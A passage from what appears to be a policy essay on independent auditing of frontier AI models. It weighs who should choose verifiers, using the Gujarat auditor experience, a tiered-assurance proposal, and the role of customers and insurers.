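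Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that competing experts should do the testing, because developers understand frontier models much better than legislators do and a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. A verifier with a better test could win clients without waiting for an official to approve the method. Developers could also pick a verifier that understands their product, whereas a lottery might assign them one that doesn't.

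This is a good argument for using private expertise and having more than one verifier. It is less convincing on who should choose between them, because verifiers competing for customers will offer what those customers want, and a developer that mainly wants legal protection will want a lenient one. The licensing regulator would have to penalize leniency heavily enough that verifiers would rather lose a client.

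Gujarat's old system, in which licensed auditors competed for clients under threat of losing their licences, is a warning about what Hadfield, Ball and Fathom propose. But it was not a fair test, because nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements and so the threat was almost empty. A regulator that checked a fifth of the work and acted on what it found might have got much better results while still letting plants choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more in Gujarat, but this incentive was evidently too weak to keep the other auditors honest.

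Brundage and colleagues take a middle position, in which developers would keep paying at the lower levels of assurance and the money would come from elsewhere only at the higher ones. This limits the expense and upheaval to the levels where a wrong answer matters most, and a young industry would not have to build a fund or an assigning body before it has enough assessors. The drawback is that current work reaches only the lowest level, so for now developers would keep paying for essentially all of it.

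Customers or financiers might act sooner than legislators. Brundage, who now runs a non-profit institute that promotes outside audits, told Fortune that large businesses, insurers or investors could push developers to commission them (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The institute's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, Trout's employer. A large customer could take the choice of assessor away from the developer by insisting on a contract that lets the customer name the assessor as well as see the report.
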